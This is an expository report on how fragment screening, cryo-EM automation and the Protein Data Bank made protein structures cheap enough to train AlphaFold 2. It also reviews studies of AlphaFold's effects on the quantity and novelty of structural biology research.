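Automated crystallography was most clearly useful when laboratories applied it to a protein they could already crystallize. In crystallographic fragment screening, experimenters solve the same protein's structure hundreds of times, each time with a different small molecule that may or may not be attached. These molecules, called fragments, are much smaller than a typical drug and usually bind weakly. Chemists enlarge or join them to make molecules that bind tightly.

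Diamond Light Source, Britain's national synchrotron, offers this as a service called XChem.

1. The laboratory grows hundreds of nearly identical crystals of one protein.
2. A machine uses pulses of sound to fire a droplet containing one fragment into the liquid around each crystal. Protein crystals are full of water-filled channels, so the fragment can drift in and reach the protein.
3. Staff lift the crystals out with the help of a semi-automatic microscope and freeze them.
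4. A robot places one crystal after another in the beam, with nobody present.
5. Software calculates an electron density for each crystal, using phases from the protein's known structure. It works out what the protein looks like with nothing attached by averaging over many crystals, then subtracts this from each result. A fragment that occupies only some of the protein molecules, and would otherwise be lost in the noise, shows up as what remains.

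XChem can process up to 1,000 crystals in less than a week, including about 36 hours of beam time, which is roughly two minutes of beam time per crystal.

Early in 2020 the team screened the main protease of SARS-CoV-2. This enzyme cuts the virus's newly made protein chain into working parts, and the virus cannot multiply without it. In the team's crystals, the enzyme's active site, where the cutting happens, was empty and open to the surrounding liquid. The team tested more than 1,250 fragments and found 74 that bound, about 6 per cent. Of these, 71 bound in the active site and three bound where two copies of the enzyme join. The team put its first results online in March, weeks after starting.

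The automation paid off here because the steps that defeated most PSI targets had to succeed only once. If F is the cost of obtaining a protein that crystallizes well, c the cost of each further measurement and n the number of measurements, then

cost per measurement = F/n + c

A PSI centre solved most of its proteins only once, so n was close to 1 and the fixed cost F dominated. Suppose F for the protease was $138,000, the PSI's average cost per structure in 2004 to 2005. Spread over 1,000 crystals, it adds $138 to the cost of each. The cost per crystal is then nearly all c, which a faster beamline reduces, so automation is worth the money. The known structure also supplies the phases for every crystal, which removes the phase problem.

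Failures also waste less. A protein that would not crystallize left a PSI centre with almost nothing, while a fragment that does not bind uses up one crystal and a couple of minutes. Chemists already knew that blocking the protease should stop the virus, so each hit usefully showed them where a piece of a drug might fit. The method's main limit is that the protein must form good crystals that survive soaking, so a difficult target must still go through the old 45 per cent steps first.

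Crystallographers worked far faster during the COVID-19 pandemic than during the SARS outbreak. Michalska and Joachimiak report that scientists determined about 20 structures of proteins from the SARS virus between 2003 and 2007, and more than 1,200 from SARS-CoV-2 by early 2021. Better instruments explain only part of the increase, since SARS had died out by 2004 and laboratories everywhere were studying the new virus.

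The COVID Moonshot, an open project to turn the protease fragments into a drug, began in March 2020. It published the fragments and invited chemists anywhere to propose molecules based on them. Volunteers sent in more than 18,000 designs. The project made and tested more than 2,400 compounds, and crystallographers solved over 490 structures of the protease with a molecule attached. The crystallographers kept pace with the chemists, who could see how one compound bound before designing the next. Making the molecules was slower, and the project could make only about one for every seven or eight designs.

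The project produced a family of potent, patent-free inhibitors that differed from existing ones. When it published its full results in 2023, its best compounds had not yet completed the safety tests required before human trials. By then, patients had been taking Paxlovid, Pfizer's drug against the same protease, for more than a year. Pfizer did not need a fragment screen to find a starting point because it began with a molecule its chemists had designed against the SARS virus almost two decades earlier.

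## Electron cryo-microscopy

Most of the PSI's targets failed before anyone had a crystal to X-ray. Electron cryo-microscopy (cryo-EM) needs no crystal. Researchers freeze a protein in a film of ice, photograph many separate copies of it with an electron beam, and use a computer to combine the pictures into a three-dimensional structure. For decades the results were usually too coarse to show atoms, and in the 1990s the method's practitioners were called "blobologists" (Patwardhan, Henderson and Russo, 2025, *Extending the reach of single-particle cryoEM*). Better cameras and software made the structures more detailed from about 2013, and by early 2026 the PDB was receiving more new structures from cryo-EM than from crystallography.

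### From a drop of protein to a structure

In the standard form of the method, a "particle" is one copy of the molecule under study.

1. The researcher purifies the protein and puts a drop of it on a grid, a small metal mesh that carries a thin foil full of holes about a micrometre across. A machine blots away most of the liquid, which leaves a thin film across each hole, and plunges the grid into liquid ethane.
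2. A microscope sends a weak beam of electrons through the frozen film, and a camera records the image. One image may show hundreds of particles, ideally lying at many different angles.
3. Software finds the particles and cuts each one out of the image. It groups those that look alike, and the researcher discards the groups that turn out to be damaged molecules, specks of ice or noise.
4. For each remaining particle, software works out five numbers: three angles that describe how the particle was turned and two shifts that locate its centre.
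5. Software uses these numbers to combine the views into a three-dimensional map. It then aligns the particles again, this time to the new map, and repeats the process until the map stops improving.
6. A person or a program fits the protein's chain of amino acids into the map.

Each step once limited resolution. Ordinary freezing produces ice crystals, which damage proteins. In the 1980s Jacques Dubochet and his colleagues found that water cooled quickly enough turns into a glass instead, which holds proteins much as they were in solution. *Probing Structural Perturbation of Biomolecules by Extracting Cryo-EM Data Heterogeneity* recounts that Dubochet later shared a Nobel Prize for work on the method.

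Electrons pose a harder problem because they break chemical bonds. Scientists have known since the 1970s that the beam destroys a molecule before a single image can record enough information to determine its structure. Operators therefore use a weak beam, which produces very grainy images. Averaging many images recovers the signal because random noise partly cancels out. The signal-to-noise ratio improves with the square root of the number of images, so averaging 10,000 images gives a hundredfold gain.

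In theory, about 1,000 perfect particle images should be enough for a resolution of 3 Å, but real images were far from perfect. The ice film shifts when the beam hits it, probably because of mechanical stress left by freezing, and this movement blurs the image. Grigorieff (2013), in *Direct detection pays off for electron cryo-microscopy*, explains that the digital cameras of the time also lost contrast and added noise because they converted electrons into light before recording the image.

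Bad images also caused alignment errors. Software often picks the wrong angles when matching a faint, blurred particle to a reference, and each wrong angle blurs the map. Until about 2013, researchers could build atomic models without crystals only for large, symmetrical objects such as certain viruses. These stand out against the ice, and each contains many copies of the same unit, so a single image provides many measurements of that unit.

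The number of particles a project needs rises steeply with the detail it aims for. Patwardhan and colleagues plot one against the other, and the relation is

N ∝ e^(B/2d²)

where N is the number of particles, d is the resolution in ångströms, and B measures how quickly fine detail fades from the images, whatever the cause. For one data set from 2003, B was 1,000 Å². Improving its resolution from 4 Å to 3 Å would have taken 36 billion times as many particles. If B is 100, the same improvement takes 11 times as many. At 20 to 30, which is about the limit that physics allows, it takes no more than about twice as many. For most proteins, then, collecting more images was hopeless until the images themselves got better.

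### Detectors, movies and statistics

Around 2012, laboratories began using cameras that detect electrons directly. These cameras were more sensitive than earlier ones and fast enough to record each exposure as a movie. Software could then track how the particles moved from frame to frame, align the frames and add them up.

Grigorieff describes the experiment that convinced many people, in which a group at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge studied the yeast ribosome. The previous record for a ribosome of this type was a resolution of about 6 Å, from 1.4 million particle images. The Cambridge group reached a finer resolution, nearly 4 Å, with about 30,000 images.

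The group's statistical software was the other part of the change. Older programs typically gave each particle the single orientation that matched best. RELION, which Sjors Scheres of the Cambridge group described in 2012, considers many orientations for each particle and weights them by their probability given the noisy image. It also estimates how much detail the data can support, which helps keep noise out of the map. cryoSPARC, which followed in 2017, made the calculations much faster on graphics processors and can produce a first rough map from the images alone. Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026), in *Cryo-EM*, name these two as the main programs behind the cryo-EM structures in the PDB.

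Correcting for movement is harder for smaller particles because each one's signal is too faint to track. In *Beam-induced motion correction for sub-megadalton cryo-EM particles*, Scheres (2014) assumed that neighbouring particles move in similar ways and estimated their paths together. His program also gave the later frames less weight in the fine detail, because the beam had damaged the molecules by then. These changes improved maps even for particles under 200 kilodaltons (kDa), less than a tenth of the mass of a ribosome.

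The alignment software depended on fast cameras for movies to correct, and the cameras' sharper images would have been much less useful without good alignment. Neither the cameras nor the software has reached its limit. Patwardhan and colleagues note that current cameras often preserve only 20 to 40 per cent of the signal at the finest detail they can record.

According to Subramaniam and colleagues, the coils in a protein chain become visible at a resolution of about 7 Å, its flat strands at 4.5 Å, most of the side chains that distinguish one amino acid from another at 3 Å, and water molecules at about 2 Å. More than a quarter of new cryo-EM structures are now better than 3 Å. A laboratory with a good sample can often expect a structure at 2 to 4 Å resolution from about a day of imaging.

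Cryo-EM also made some sample preparation less demanding, because software can sort a mixture of molecules after imaging, whereas a crystal needs identical ones. In *A cost-effective 200 kV cryo-EM core facility for high resolution single*, Gauvin, Findlay and colleagues (2026) at Montana State University took a mixture of whole and dissociated bacterial ribosomes and obtained eight high-resolution structures of the larger subunit alone, in different shapes and stages of assembly. For their first project, they solved the 1.86 Å structure of an iron-storing protein that had resisted crystallization.

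### Thousands of images a day

When microscopists used film, they took one plate at a time and scanned each by hand. Three programs automated the work: Leginon, described in 2000; SerialEM, described in 2005; and EPU, sold by the microscope maker FEI, now part of Thermo Fisher. They work in much the same way, photographing the whole grid at low magnification and picking out squares of the mesh where the ice looks thin and even. They then centre the beam on one hole after another, focus on the foil beside each hole to avoid damaging the proteins, and record the exposure.

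Moving the grid between exposures wastes time because the stage must settle before the next image. Newer routines keep the grid still and steer the beam to several holes in turn. In 2020, *Assessing the JEOL CRYO ARM 300 for high-throughput automated single-particle cryo-EM* reported one to four images per stage position and 1,000 to 2,400 images a day. A year later, *Coma-corrected rapid single-particle cryo-EM data collection on the CRYO ARM 300* reported more than 6,000 a day on the same model. The Montana microscope now covers 25 holes from each position and records 5,000 to 10,000 images a day. A US national centre lists up to 18,000 a day for its fastest instruments.

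Some of the gain came from small adjustments. By default, SerialEM waits one second for every micrometre the beam has shifted, or seven seconds for the outermost of the 25 holes. The Montana group cut this to around half a second and saw no loss of quality. An exposure there lasts about two seconds, and at 400 images an hour each image takes nine seconds in all. By the bottleneck formula, even an instantaneous exposure would raise the rate by less than a third.

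At these speeds, imaging no longer holds up most projects. The 2021 report found that one night yields over 3,000 images, enough for many samples, and that the remaining delay came from checking the grid and choosing the holes. EPU now uses AI to make many of those choices. Building the atomic model, the last step, is also much faster, since machine-learning programs can do it almost instantly from a good 3 Å map, and researchers can often start from an AlphaFold prediction.

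### Overtaking crystallography

Subramaniam and colleagues report that the number of cryo-EM maps deposited in the public archives doubled every 2.5 years for about two decades, and that growth has recently become linear. The PDB's yearly releases, which are atomic models rather than maps, show a similar change.

| Year | Cryo-EM structures released | For every 100 X-ray structures |
|---|---|---|
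| 2012 | 67 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 192 | 2 |
| 2016 | 412 | 4 |
| 2018 | 882 | 9 |
| 2020 | 2,386 | 21 |
| 2022 | 4,104 | 42 |
| 2024 | 5,789 | 63 |
| 2025 | 7,240 | 72 |

The number of structures released each year doubled about every 19 months from 2012 to 2020. From 2020 to 2025 it doubled about every three years, though it still rose by nearly 1,000 a year. The Electron Microscopy Data Bank, which archives the maps, took 17 years to reach 10,000 entries, in 2019. In 2025 alone it released more than 10,000, according to wwPDB (2025), the partnership that runs both archives.

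Whether cryo-EM has overtaken crystallography depends on whether one counts depositions or releases. Scientists deposit a structure when they have finished it, but the archive usually holds it back until the paper appears, so releases lag behind depositions. Of the 20,974 structures deposited in 2025, 45.3 per cent came from cryo-EM and 53.1 per cent from X-ray crystallography, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. In the first quarter of 2026 the shares were 54.5 and 44.5 per cent (RCSB PDB, 2026). One can estimate the figures for each of the quarters between by combining the yearly total with the figures that RCSB PDB (2025) gave at midyear and RCSB PDB gave in the autumn.

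| Depositions | Cryo-EM | X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 43.3% | 54.9% |
| July to September 2025 | about 42% | about 56% |
| October to December 2025 | about 53% | about 46% |
| January to March 2026 | 54.5% | 44.5% |

Quarterly cryo-EM depositions overtook X-ray depositions in the last quarter of 2025. Cryo-EM depositions rose by about 300 from the previous quarter while X-ray depositions fell by about 800, so the change in lead came mostly from the drop in crystallography. X-ray counts are uneven, perhaps because one fragment screen can add hundreds of structures at once, and another large screen could put crystallography ahead again for a quarter. The long-term shift toward cryo-EM is more certain, since crystallography's yearly output has been flat for a decade while cryo-EM's keeps rising.

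Early in 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues predicted that cryo-EM and crystallography would reach parity within months, but crystallography was still well ahead in releases for the year as a whole. Subramaniam and colleagues reported about 7,200 cryo-EM "depositions" for 2025, but that figure matches the number of structures released, and about 9,500 were deposited.

Neither count measures the number of discoveries. One cryo-EM data set often produces several entries because the software separates different shapes of the same molecule, and the archive holds about 300 entries for respiratory complexes from various organisms. Cryo-EM's contribution is clearer for protein complexes from cell membranes, which are hard to crystallize. For those in their natural form, scientists have deposited more than ten times as many cryo-EM structures as X-ray ones.

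### Samples that spoil on the grid

Patwardhan and colleagues praise automation but blame it for hiding how many frozen particles are damaged and how many images are bad. A person taking images one at a time would have thrown the bad ones out at once, but an automated microscope keeps collecting. With enough images, software can usually find some good particles, and the final structure sometimes uses 0.1 per cent of the particles or less, which can mean less than one useful particle per image.

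The waste shows up as microscope time:

images needed = good particles needed / (particles per image × share that are good)

Suppose a structure needs 100,000 good particles and each image shows 300 particles. If half of them are good, the project needs about 670 images, which a microscope recording 10,000 images a day can collect in a couple of hours. If 0.1 per cent are good, it needs about 330,000 images, which take 33 days.

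Much of the damage probably happens just before freezing. A typical sample is between 0.1 and 1 per cent protein by volume, yet the images often show particles packed side by side. Patwardhan and colleagues infer that the proteins have gathered at the surface of the film, where water meets air, at more than a hundred times their original concentration. This may help researchers who have little protein, but many proteins unfold at the surface. Others all settle in the same orientation, so the images lack the side views the software needs.

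The share of candidate particles lost varies widely between proteins. In Montana, 72 per cent were kept for the iron-storing protein, compared with 11 per cent (2.1 million of 19 million) for an enzyme that gut bacteria use to take iron from haem. The 11 per cent figure exaggerates the loss, because the program picked candidates by size alone, and many of them were probably never proteins.

Patwardhan and colleagues think that better specimen preparation, followed by another round of automation, could make structure determination as reliable as DNA sequencing has been for decades. The comparison is fair for the later steps, where the microscope and software already work the same way for nearly all samples. It is harder to accept for specimen preparation. Adapters let one set of chemicals work on every DNA fragment, but proteins have no equivalent, and a grid or buffer that protects one protein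 may do nothing for the next.

Proteins also still have to get through the steps before the grid. At the PSI's success rates, only 9 in 100 would reach it, and better specimen preparation would not help the rest.

### Small proteins

Cryo-EM works poorly for small proteins because they scatter too few electrons for the software to determine each particle's orientation. Proteins under 50 kDa make up less than 2 per cent of the maps in the archive, according to Subramaniam and colleagues. This is a serious gap because many human proteins are no larger than 50 kDa, or about 450 amino acids. Particles of 50 to 100 kDa account for about 6.5 per cent of the maps and those of 100 to 250 kDa for about 32 per cent, and both groups are growing.

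Patwardhan and colleagues fitted a curve to the best structures of each size as of April 2024:

1/R = 14 × ln(M/23,000) / M^(1/3)

where R is the resolution in ångströms and M is the mass in daltons. The logarithm describes how alignment improves as particles get heavier. The cube root, which stands for the particle's width, describes the loss of detail in very large particles. The formula gives 1.8 Å at 500 kDa, 2.3 Å at 100 kDa, 3.4 Å at 50 kDa and 8.4 Å at 30 kDa, and it allows no structure at all below 23 kDa. It summarizes what laboratories had managed by then and is no law of physics. Some groups have already solved particles of 32 and 40 kDa, one of them by picking half-molecules of haemoglobin out of images of the whole.

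A laser phase plate, which delays some of the electrons with a focused laser beam, raises contrast and should make small particles easier to align. Until such devices are common, crystallography will remain the usual method for small proteins. Crystallography also damages molecules less, because a crystal spreads the radiation over a huge number of copies. In a typical cryo-EM sample, the radiation from the first movie frame alone is enough to strip chemical groups from some amino acids, and Patwardhan and colleagues complain that most practitioners do not mention this damage.

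### What a microscope costs

The best microscopes accelerate electrons to 300 kiloelectronvolts (keV). *Cryo-electron microscopy*, a British guide from 2019, puts the cost of setting up one such instrument, with a simpler one for testing samples, at about £6 million, plus £500,000 a year to run them. Four Scottish universities had to pool their resources to build a centre. If the equipment lasts ten years and collects data on 250 days a year, a day of imaging costs about £4,400. A good sample needs roughly one day, so imaging costs far less than the $138,000 per structure that the PSI's centres were spending in 2004 to 2005, though that figure also covered making the protein. A sample in which only 0.1 per cent of the particles are good would need a month of imaging, costing over £140,000.

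Gauvin and colleagues chose a 200 keV microscope for Montana. The whole facility cost $3.46 million, excluding building work but including the camera, a second microscope and three years of servicing. They report routinely getting resolutions better than 3 Å for proteins over 100 kDa.

Richard Henderson and Christopher Russo argue for lowering the electron energy to 100 keV. Slower electrons give more signal for the same amount of damage, and calculations suggest that about 100 keV is best for more than 90 per cent of biological samples. The field moved to 300 keV because older cameras and lenses worked better there. Their 2023 paper with McMullan, Naydenova and others, *Structure determination by cryoEM at 100 keV*, describes a prototype microscope that they say could cost a tenth as much as current models. They used it to solve eleven structures at 2.6 to 4.5 Å, each from a single day's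 data. A 300 keV microscope still gave resolutions 10 to 25 per cent better from comparable images. Henderson and Russo are inventors on a patent application for the design, and some of their co-authors worked for companies that make its parts.

The price of the microscope is only part of the cost of cryo-EM. *Rational acquisition of laboratory equipment* models the ten-year cost of a screening microscope, assuming €2 million to buy it and about €3.4 million for installation, servicing, supplies and staff. On these figures, cutting the purchase price tenfold would lower the total by only a third, or somewhat more if servicing also got cheaper.

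The stronger argument for cheap microscopes is that they would let laboratories check their own samples quickly. McMullan and colleagues call specimen quality the most limiting factor in modern cryo-EM, yet most laboratories send their grids to a shared facility and may wait weeks to learn that a sample was bad. An operator could change samples in the prototype in about 15 minutes, so a team could freeze a grid, examine it, adjust the preparation and try again several times in a morning. Working by hand, the operator could take only about 60 images an hour but could skip the bad areas.

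A virus laboratory at Duke University keeps a commercial 100 keV microscope at the back of its protein-purification room. Pathirage, Dutta and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the manufacturer, describe how the group uses it in *An integrated workflow for structural virology with a 100 keV electron microscope*. They report that the group has no dedicated microscopist. Its 14 trained users share the maintenance, and beginners learn to run the machine within a month. Users check new grids in the morning and leave the microscope collecting data from the best one overnight. With a direct detector, they obtained maps of coronavirus spike proteins at 3.7 to 4.1 Å, good enough to build atomic models. The group still uses a 300 keV microscope for finer detail, and deletes the cheaper machine's data once it has a better map.

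## From the archive of protein structures to AlphaFold

Crystallographers and microscopists deposit the structures they publish in the PDB. Few of them had planned for the archive to be used to train a prediction program, but DeepMind, Google's AI company, used it to train AlphaFold 2. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted most protein structures about as accurately as experiments had determined them. DNA sequencers had supplied the protein sequences it learned from, and crystallography had supplied most of the structures.

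### How related sequences reveal a shape

Every three bases of a gene specify one amino acid, so anyone who has sequenced a gene can work out the sequence of its protein. Cheap sequencing has filled public databases with hundreds of millions of protein sequences. Fewer than one in a thousand of these proteins has an experimentally determined structure, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Many of the sequences are versions of the same protein in different species, and comparing them gives clues to its shape.

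In this invented example, six species have these versions of a protein eight amino acids long, and each letter stands for one amino acid.

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | G | K | A | L | S | V | E | T |
| Mouse | G | E | A | L | T | V | K | T |
| Chicken | G | K | S | L | S | I | E | T |
| Frog | G | E | S | L | S | V | K | T |
| Fly | G | K | A | L | T | V | E | T |
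| Yeast | G | E | A | L | S | I | K | T |

1. A program finds the related sequences in the databases and lines them up, so that each column shows the same position in every species. The result is called an alignment.
2. Positions 1, 4 and 8 never change. They probably matter to the protein, but they give no clue to which positions lie close together.
3. Position 3 can be A or S whichever letter position 2 has, so these two positions seem to vary independently.
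4. Positions 2 and 7 always change together. Where one is K, the other is E. K carries a positive charge and E a negative one, so they attract each other. A mutation in only one of them would leave two like charges that repel, and a second mutation that restored the attraction would help the protein survive.
5. Positions 2 and 7 therefore probably touch, which means that the chain folds back on itself between them.

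Enough pairs like this rule out nearly all the shapes a chain could take, but six sequences are far too few to identify them. If someone shuffled the letters in column 7, they would still match column 2 perfectly one time in 20. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions, so at that rate over 2,000 pairs would match by chance. Closely related species also share mutations because they inherited them together. A reliable signal requires many sequences from distant relatives, which only cheap sequencing could supply. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, note that AlphaFold's predictions tend to be less certain for proteins with few known relatives.

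### What AlphaFold 2 learned from the archive

Biologists had used such correlations before AlphaFold 2, a neural network that learned from solved examples how to turn an alignment into a structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two tables at the core of the network. One holds the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. The network updates each table from the other in 48 successive blocks. It also compares pairs in groups of three, because if position A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. A final stage places each amino acid in space and adjusts them all, and the network then runs again with its own result as a starting point.

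The PDB supplied the correct answers for training AlphaFold. Jumper and colleagues used structures released up to the end of April 2018. Mohnen and Gans put the number of structures at about 170,000, which looks too high because the whole archive held just over 145,000 late that year, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*.

DeepMind then added the network's own predictions to the training data. The trained network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, most of which had no experimentally determined structure. The team kept the predictions in which the network had most confidence and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. This made the program considerably more accurate. However, training on the PDB alone already gave high accuracy, and the network that produced the extra examples could not have been trained without the PDB.

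AlphaFold 2 also attaches a confidence score, from 0 to 100, to each amino acid. The score tracks the real error fairly well, so a biologist can often tell which parts of a prediction to trust.

### Why the archive was usable

The PDB opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank*. Hill and Stein write that since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure to publish a paper about it. The archive therefore collected almost everything, from famous enzymes to bacterial proteins that hardly anyone cited. It also took in structures that never led to a paper, including many from the structural genomics centres.

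Each entry lists the positions of a molecule's atoms in a standard format, and expert curators check it before release. Helen Berman, a co-founder of the archive, emphasized the standard format and the expert curation in an interview with Nature that Sandwalk (2024) excerpts. She thought AlphaFold would have been "extremely difficult" without the PDB. The archive also needed steady funding. The US government has funded it continuously since 1971, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*.

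A training set alone would not have shown whether a prediction program worked. That evidence came from the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. Experimenters give the organisers structures they have solved but not yet released. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predictions, which the organisers compare with the real structures. Nobody can look up the answers. The main score is

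GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 Å of their true position once the two structures are laid over each other as closely as possible, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A model with 50, 70, 85 and 95 per cent at the four distances scores 75. The assessors treated 90 as equivalent to an experiment.

According to Hill and Stein, the winners' average score rarely passed 40 up to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's typical error in backbone position was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues also found a typical error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 protein chains that had entered the PDB after training and had no close relative in the training data.

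### What the archive would cost to replace

The PDB passed 250,000 entries at the end of February 2026, according to RCSB PDB. In 2014, when it held nearly 90,000, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimated that determining them all again would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, based on about $70,000 per structure at the structural genomics centres.

At the same price, 250,000 entries would cost $17.5 billion. This is an overestimate because many entries show the same protein with different molecules attached. Hill and Stein removed such near-duplicates from an earlier copy of the archive and were left with 73 per cent of it. Applying that share lowers the estimate to about $13 billion, or $18 billion at $100,000 per structure, a rougher figure that Hill and Stein take from a 2017 study by Sullivan, Brennan-Tonetta and Marxen. Both prices are averages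 and a poor guide to the cost of difficult proteins, so the true total could well be higher. DeepMind paid none of it because the archive is free for anyone to use.

### Did AlphaFold vindicate the Protein Structure Initiative?

In 2007, critics of the PSI asked what its thousands of unfamiliar structures were for. AlphaFold seems to be one answer. *The evolution of structural genomics* credits the field's structures and the data infrastructure that developed around them, along with deep learning, with helping to bring about a revolution in computational biology.

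Nobody appears to have measured how much the PSI's structures contributed to AlphaFold's training or accuracy. The direct test would be to train the network without them and compare its accuracy on CASP's targets. The closest evidence is a remark in *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* that crystal structures from the PSI's northeastern centre were "probably included" in the training data.

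The PSI's 6,920 structures were a little under 5 per cent of the archive in 2018. They were unusually varied because the centres chose proteins from families with no known structure. The 2007 panel found that 71 per cent of the PSI's chains were novel, against 16 per cent elsewhere. At those rates, the PSI would have supplied about a quarter of the novel chains that crystallographers added from 2001 to 2015. A network probably learns more from novel examples than from further copies of a familiar enzyme. But other laboratories would eventually have solved some of the same proteins, and AlphaFold might have performed nearly as well without the rest.

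The PSI's plan to have software model the relatives of each solved protein looks better in hindsight, since AlphaFold 2 largely removed the 2007 panel's objection that such models were too rough. But the critics were arguing about how to spend a limited budget in 2007, when good models were more than a decade away. On the available evidence, the PSI contributed usefully to AlphaFold 2's success, which came five years after the PSI's funding ended, but the size of that contribution is unknown.

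### More structures, or different ones?

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021 with 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later its public database covered more than 200 million proteins. Economists and other researchers have used the release as a natural experiment. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared scientists who cited AlphaFold 2 with similar structural biologists who did not. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) tracked the share of projects that studied novel proteins. Hill and Stein looked at the whole archive before and after the release, while Mohnen and Gans compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly.

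| Study | Number of experimental structures | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Almost unchanged to early 2024 | Little shift towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly |
| Mohnen and Gans | 41% higher for fully predicted proteins | No rise in first structures; fewer new folds |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | 45 to 49% higher for AlphaFold users | Users' structures more novel |
| Sun and colleagues | Not the main subject | A long decline in novelty stopped |

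The results on quantity conflict less than they seem to. Mohnen and Gans measured a gap that opened between two groups of proteins, which can happen if laboratories move their effort from one group to the other, with no rise in the total. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared scientists, and they acknowledge that those who took up AlphaFold may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with. They matched the groups on past publications, field and location, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Their institute, the Innovation Growth Lab, received support from Google DeepMind for the study but states that it kept full control of the methodology. Hill and Stein's flat trend is the better guide to the field's total output.

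The total probably stayed flat because predictions help most directly with phasing, which had been one of the faster steps for years. A predicted structure can now supply a crystal's approximate phases, just as a solved relative can. Among crystal structures with no solved relative, the share that used this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points from just under half. By early 2024, more than half of such structures that named a starting model had started from an AlphaFold prediction. Most projects fail at earlier steps, where a prediction helps only indirectly, for example by suggesting where to trim the chain.

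The disagreement about novelty comes partly from definitions. Sun and colleagues counted a protein as novel if no protein in the archive a year earlier was at least 70 per cent identical to it. By that measure, novelty had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but then levelled off, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. A protein that is 50 per cent identical to a solved one counts as novel, although its overall shape is probably already known. Mohnen and Gans measured how far each protein was from its nearest solved relative, and found that new entries clustered near solved ones. Both findings would hold if scientists were moving to proteins different enough to meet the 70 per cent definition but still similar to solved ones.

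Sun and colleagues also found that papers citing AlphaFold dealt with 38 per cent more novel proteins than other papers. This is weaker evidence that AlphaFold caused the shift, because researchers who have already chosen a protein with no solved relative have the most reason to use a prediction.

### Biology, drugs and patents

AlphaFold had a clearer effect on biologists who use structures without determining them. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins, of which about 8 per cent had an experimental structure before the release. Those proteins gained little from a prediction, so they served as the comparison group. Relative to them, papers on the other proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent, and by 35 to 40 per cent in 2024. The proteins with structures had at least nine times as many papers to begin with, so even a large percentage increase for the others is modest in absolute terms.

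One of these papers came from the laboratory of the biochemist Andrea Pauli, which studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-studied protein led the team to suspect that this protein, Tmem81, formed a complex with two other sperm proteins. Further experiments supported this hypothesis.

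Hill and Stein found no such increase in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins and saw no significant shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of these tests private. Hill and Stein suggest that drug makers first need to know what a protein does in a disease, which its structure alone does not reveal. Drug developers lacked much the same knowledge after genomes were sequenced.

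Evidence from citations is mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers building on AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, a result that Google DeepMind (2025) publicises, but they found no significant link for individual researchers or laboratories. Patent citations were 37 per cent higher for papers, 34 per cent for laboratories and 23 per cent for researchers, but only 100 patents cited papers that directly referenced AlphaFold 2. Publication counts rose by 2.5 per cent for researchers and 5.1 per cent for laboratories. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, estimate that AlphaFold increased structural biologists' collaboration with computer scientists by 0.48 per cent and had no measurable effect on their collaboration with other fields.

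### Where prediction still falls short

CASP's choice of problems is a good indicator of what remains unsolved. The contest used about 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds. For the seventeenth, in 2026, the organisers have narrowed the contest to areas where deep learning methods are "not yet adequate" and where success would have major practical uses. RCSB PDB reports that this narrower focus makes good targets harder to find.

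Many of the gaps involve proteins that move or interact with other molecules. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a single shape, but many proteins change shape as they work or when a drug binds. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences*, a 2026 review, lists movement, flexibility and the chemical changes that cells make to finished proteins among the remaining problems. The static shape can also be wrong. In a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, cited by Hill and Stein, roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position.

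AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind DNA, drugs and other molecules. *CryoAtlas* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 618 cryo-EM structures. AlphaFold 3's models had the most realistic chemical geometry of any program tested, but they did not fit the experimental maps closely, and their accuracy dropped sharply for long proteins. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the other programs had access to the maps and AlphaFold 3 did not. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the essayist couteiral argues that AlphaFold 3 tends to memorise its training data and cannot be trusted the way AlphaFold 2 can.

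These weaknesses largely come from gaps in the archive, which holds many single, stable shapes but far fewer examples of one protein in several shapes or bound to many different drugs. AlphaFold 2 came almost fifty years after the PDB opened, and it depended on the archive's common format, its checks and a blind test with a clear right answer. It is good evidence that AI can learn a great deal from such a record, but poor evidence that it can make up for the lack of one.

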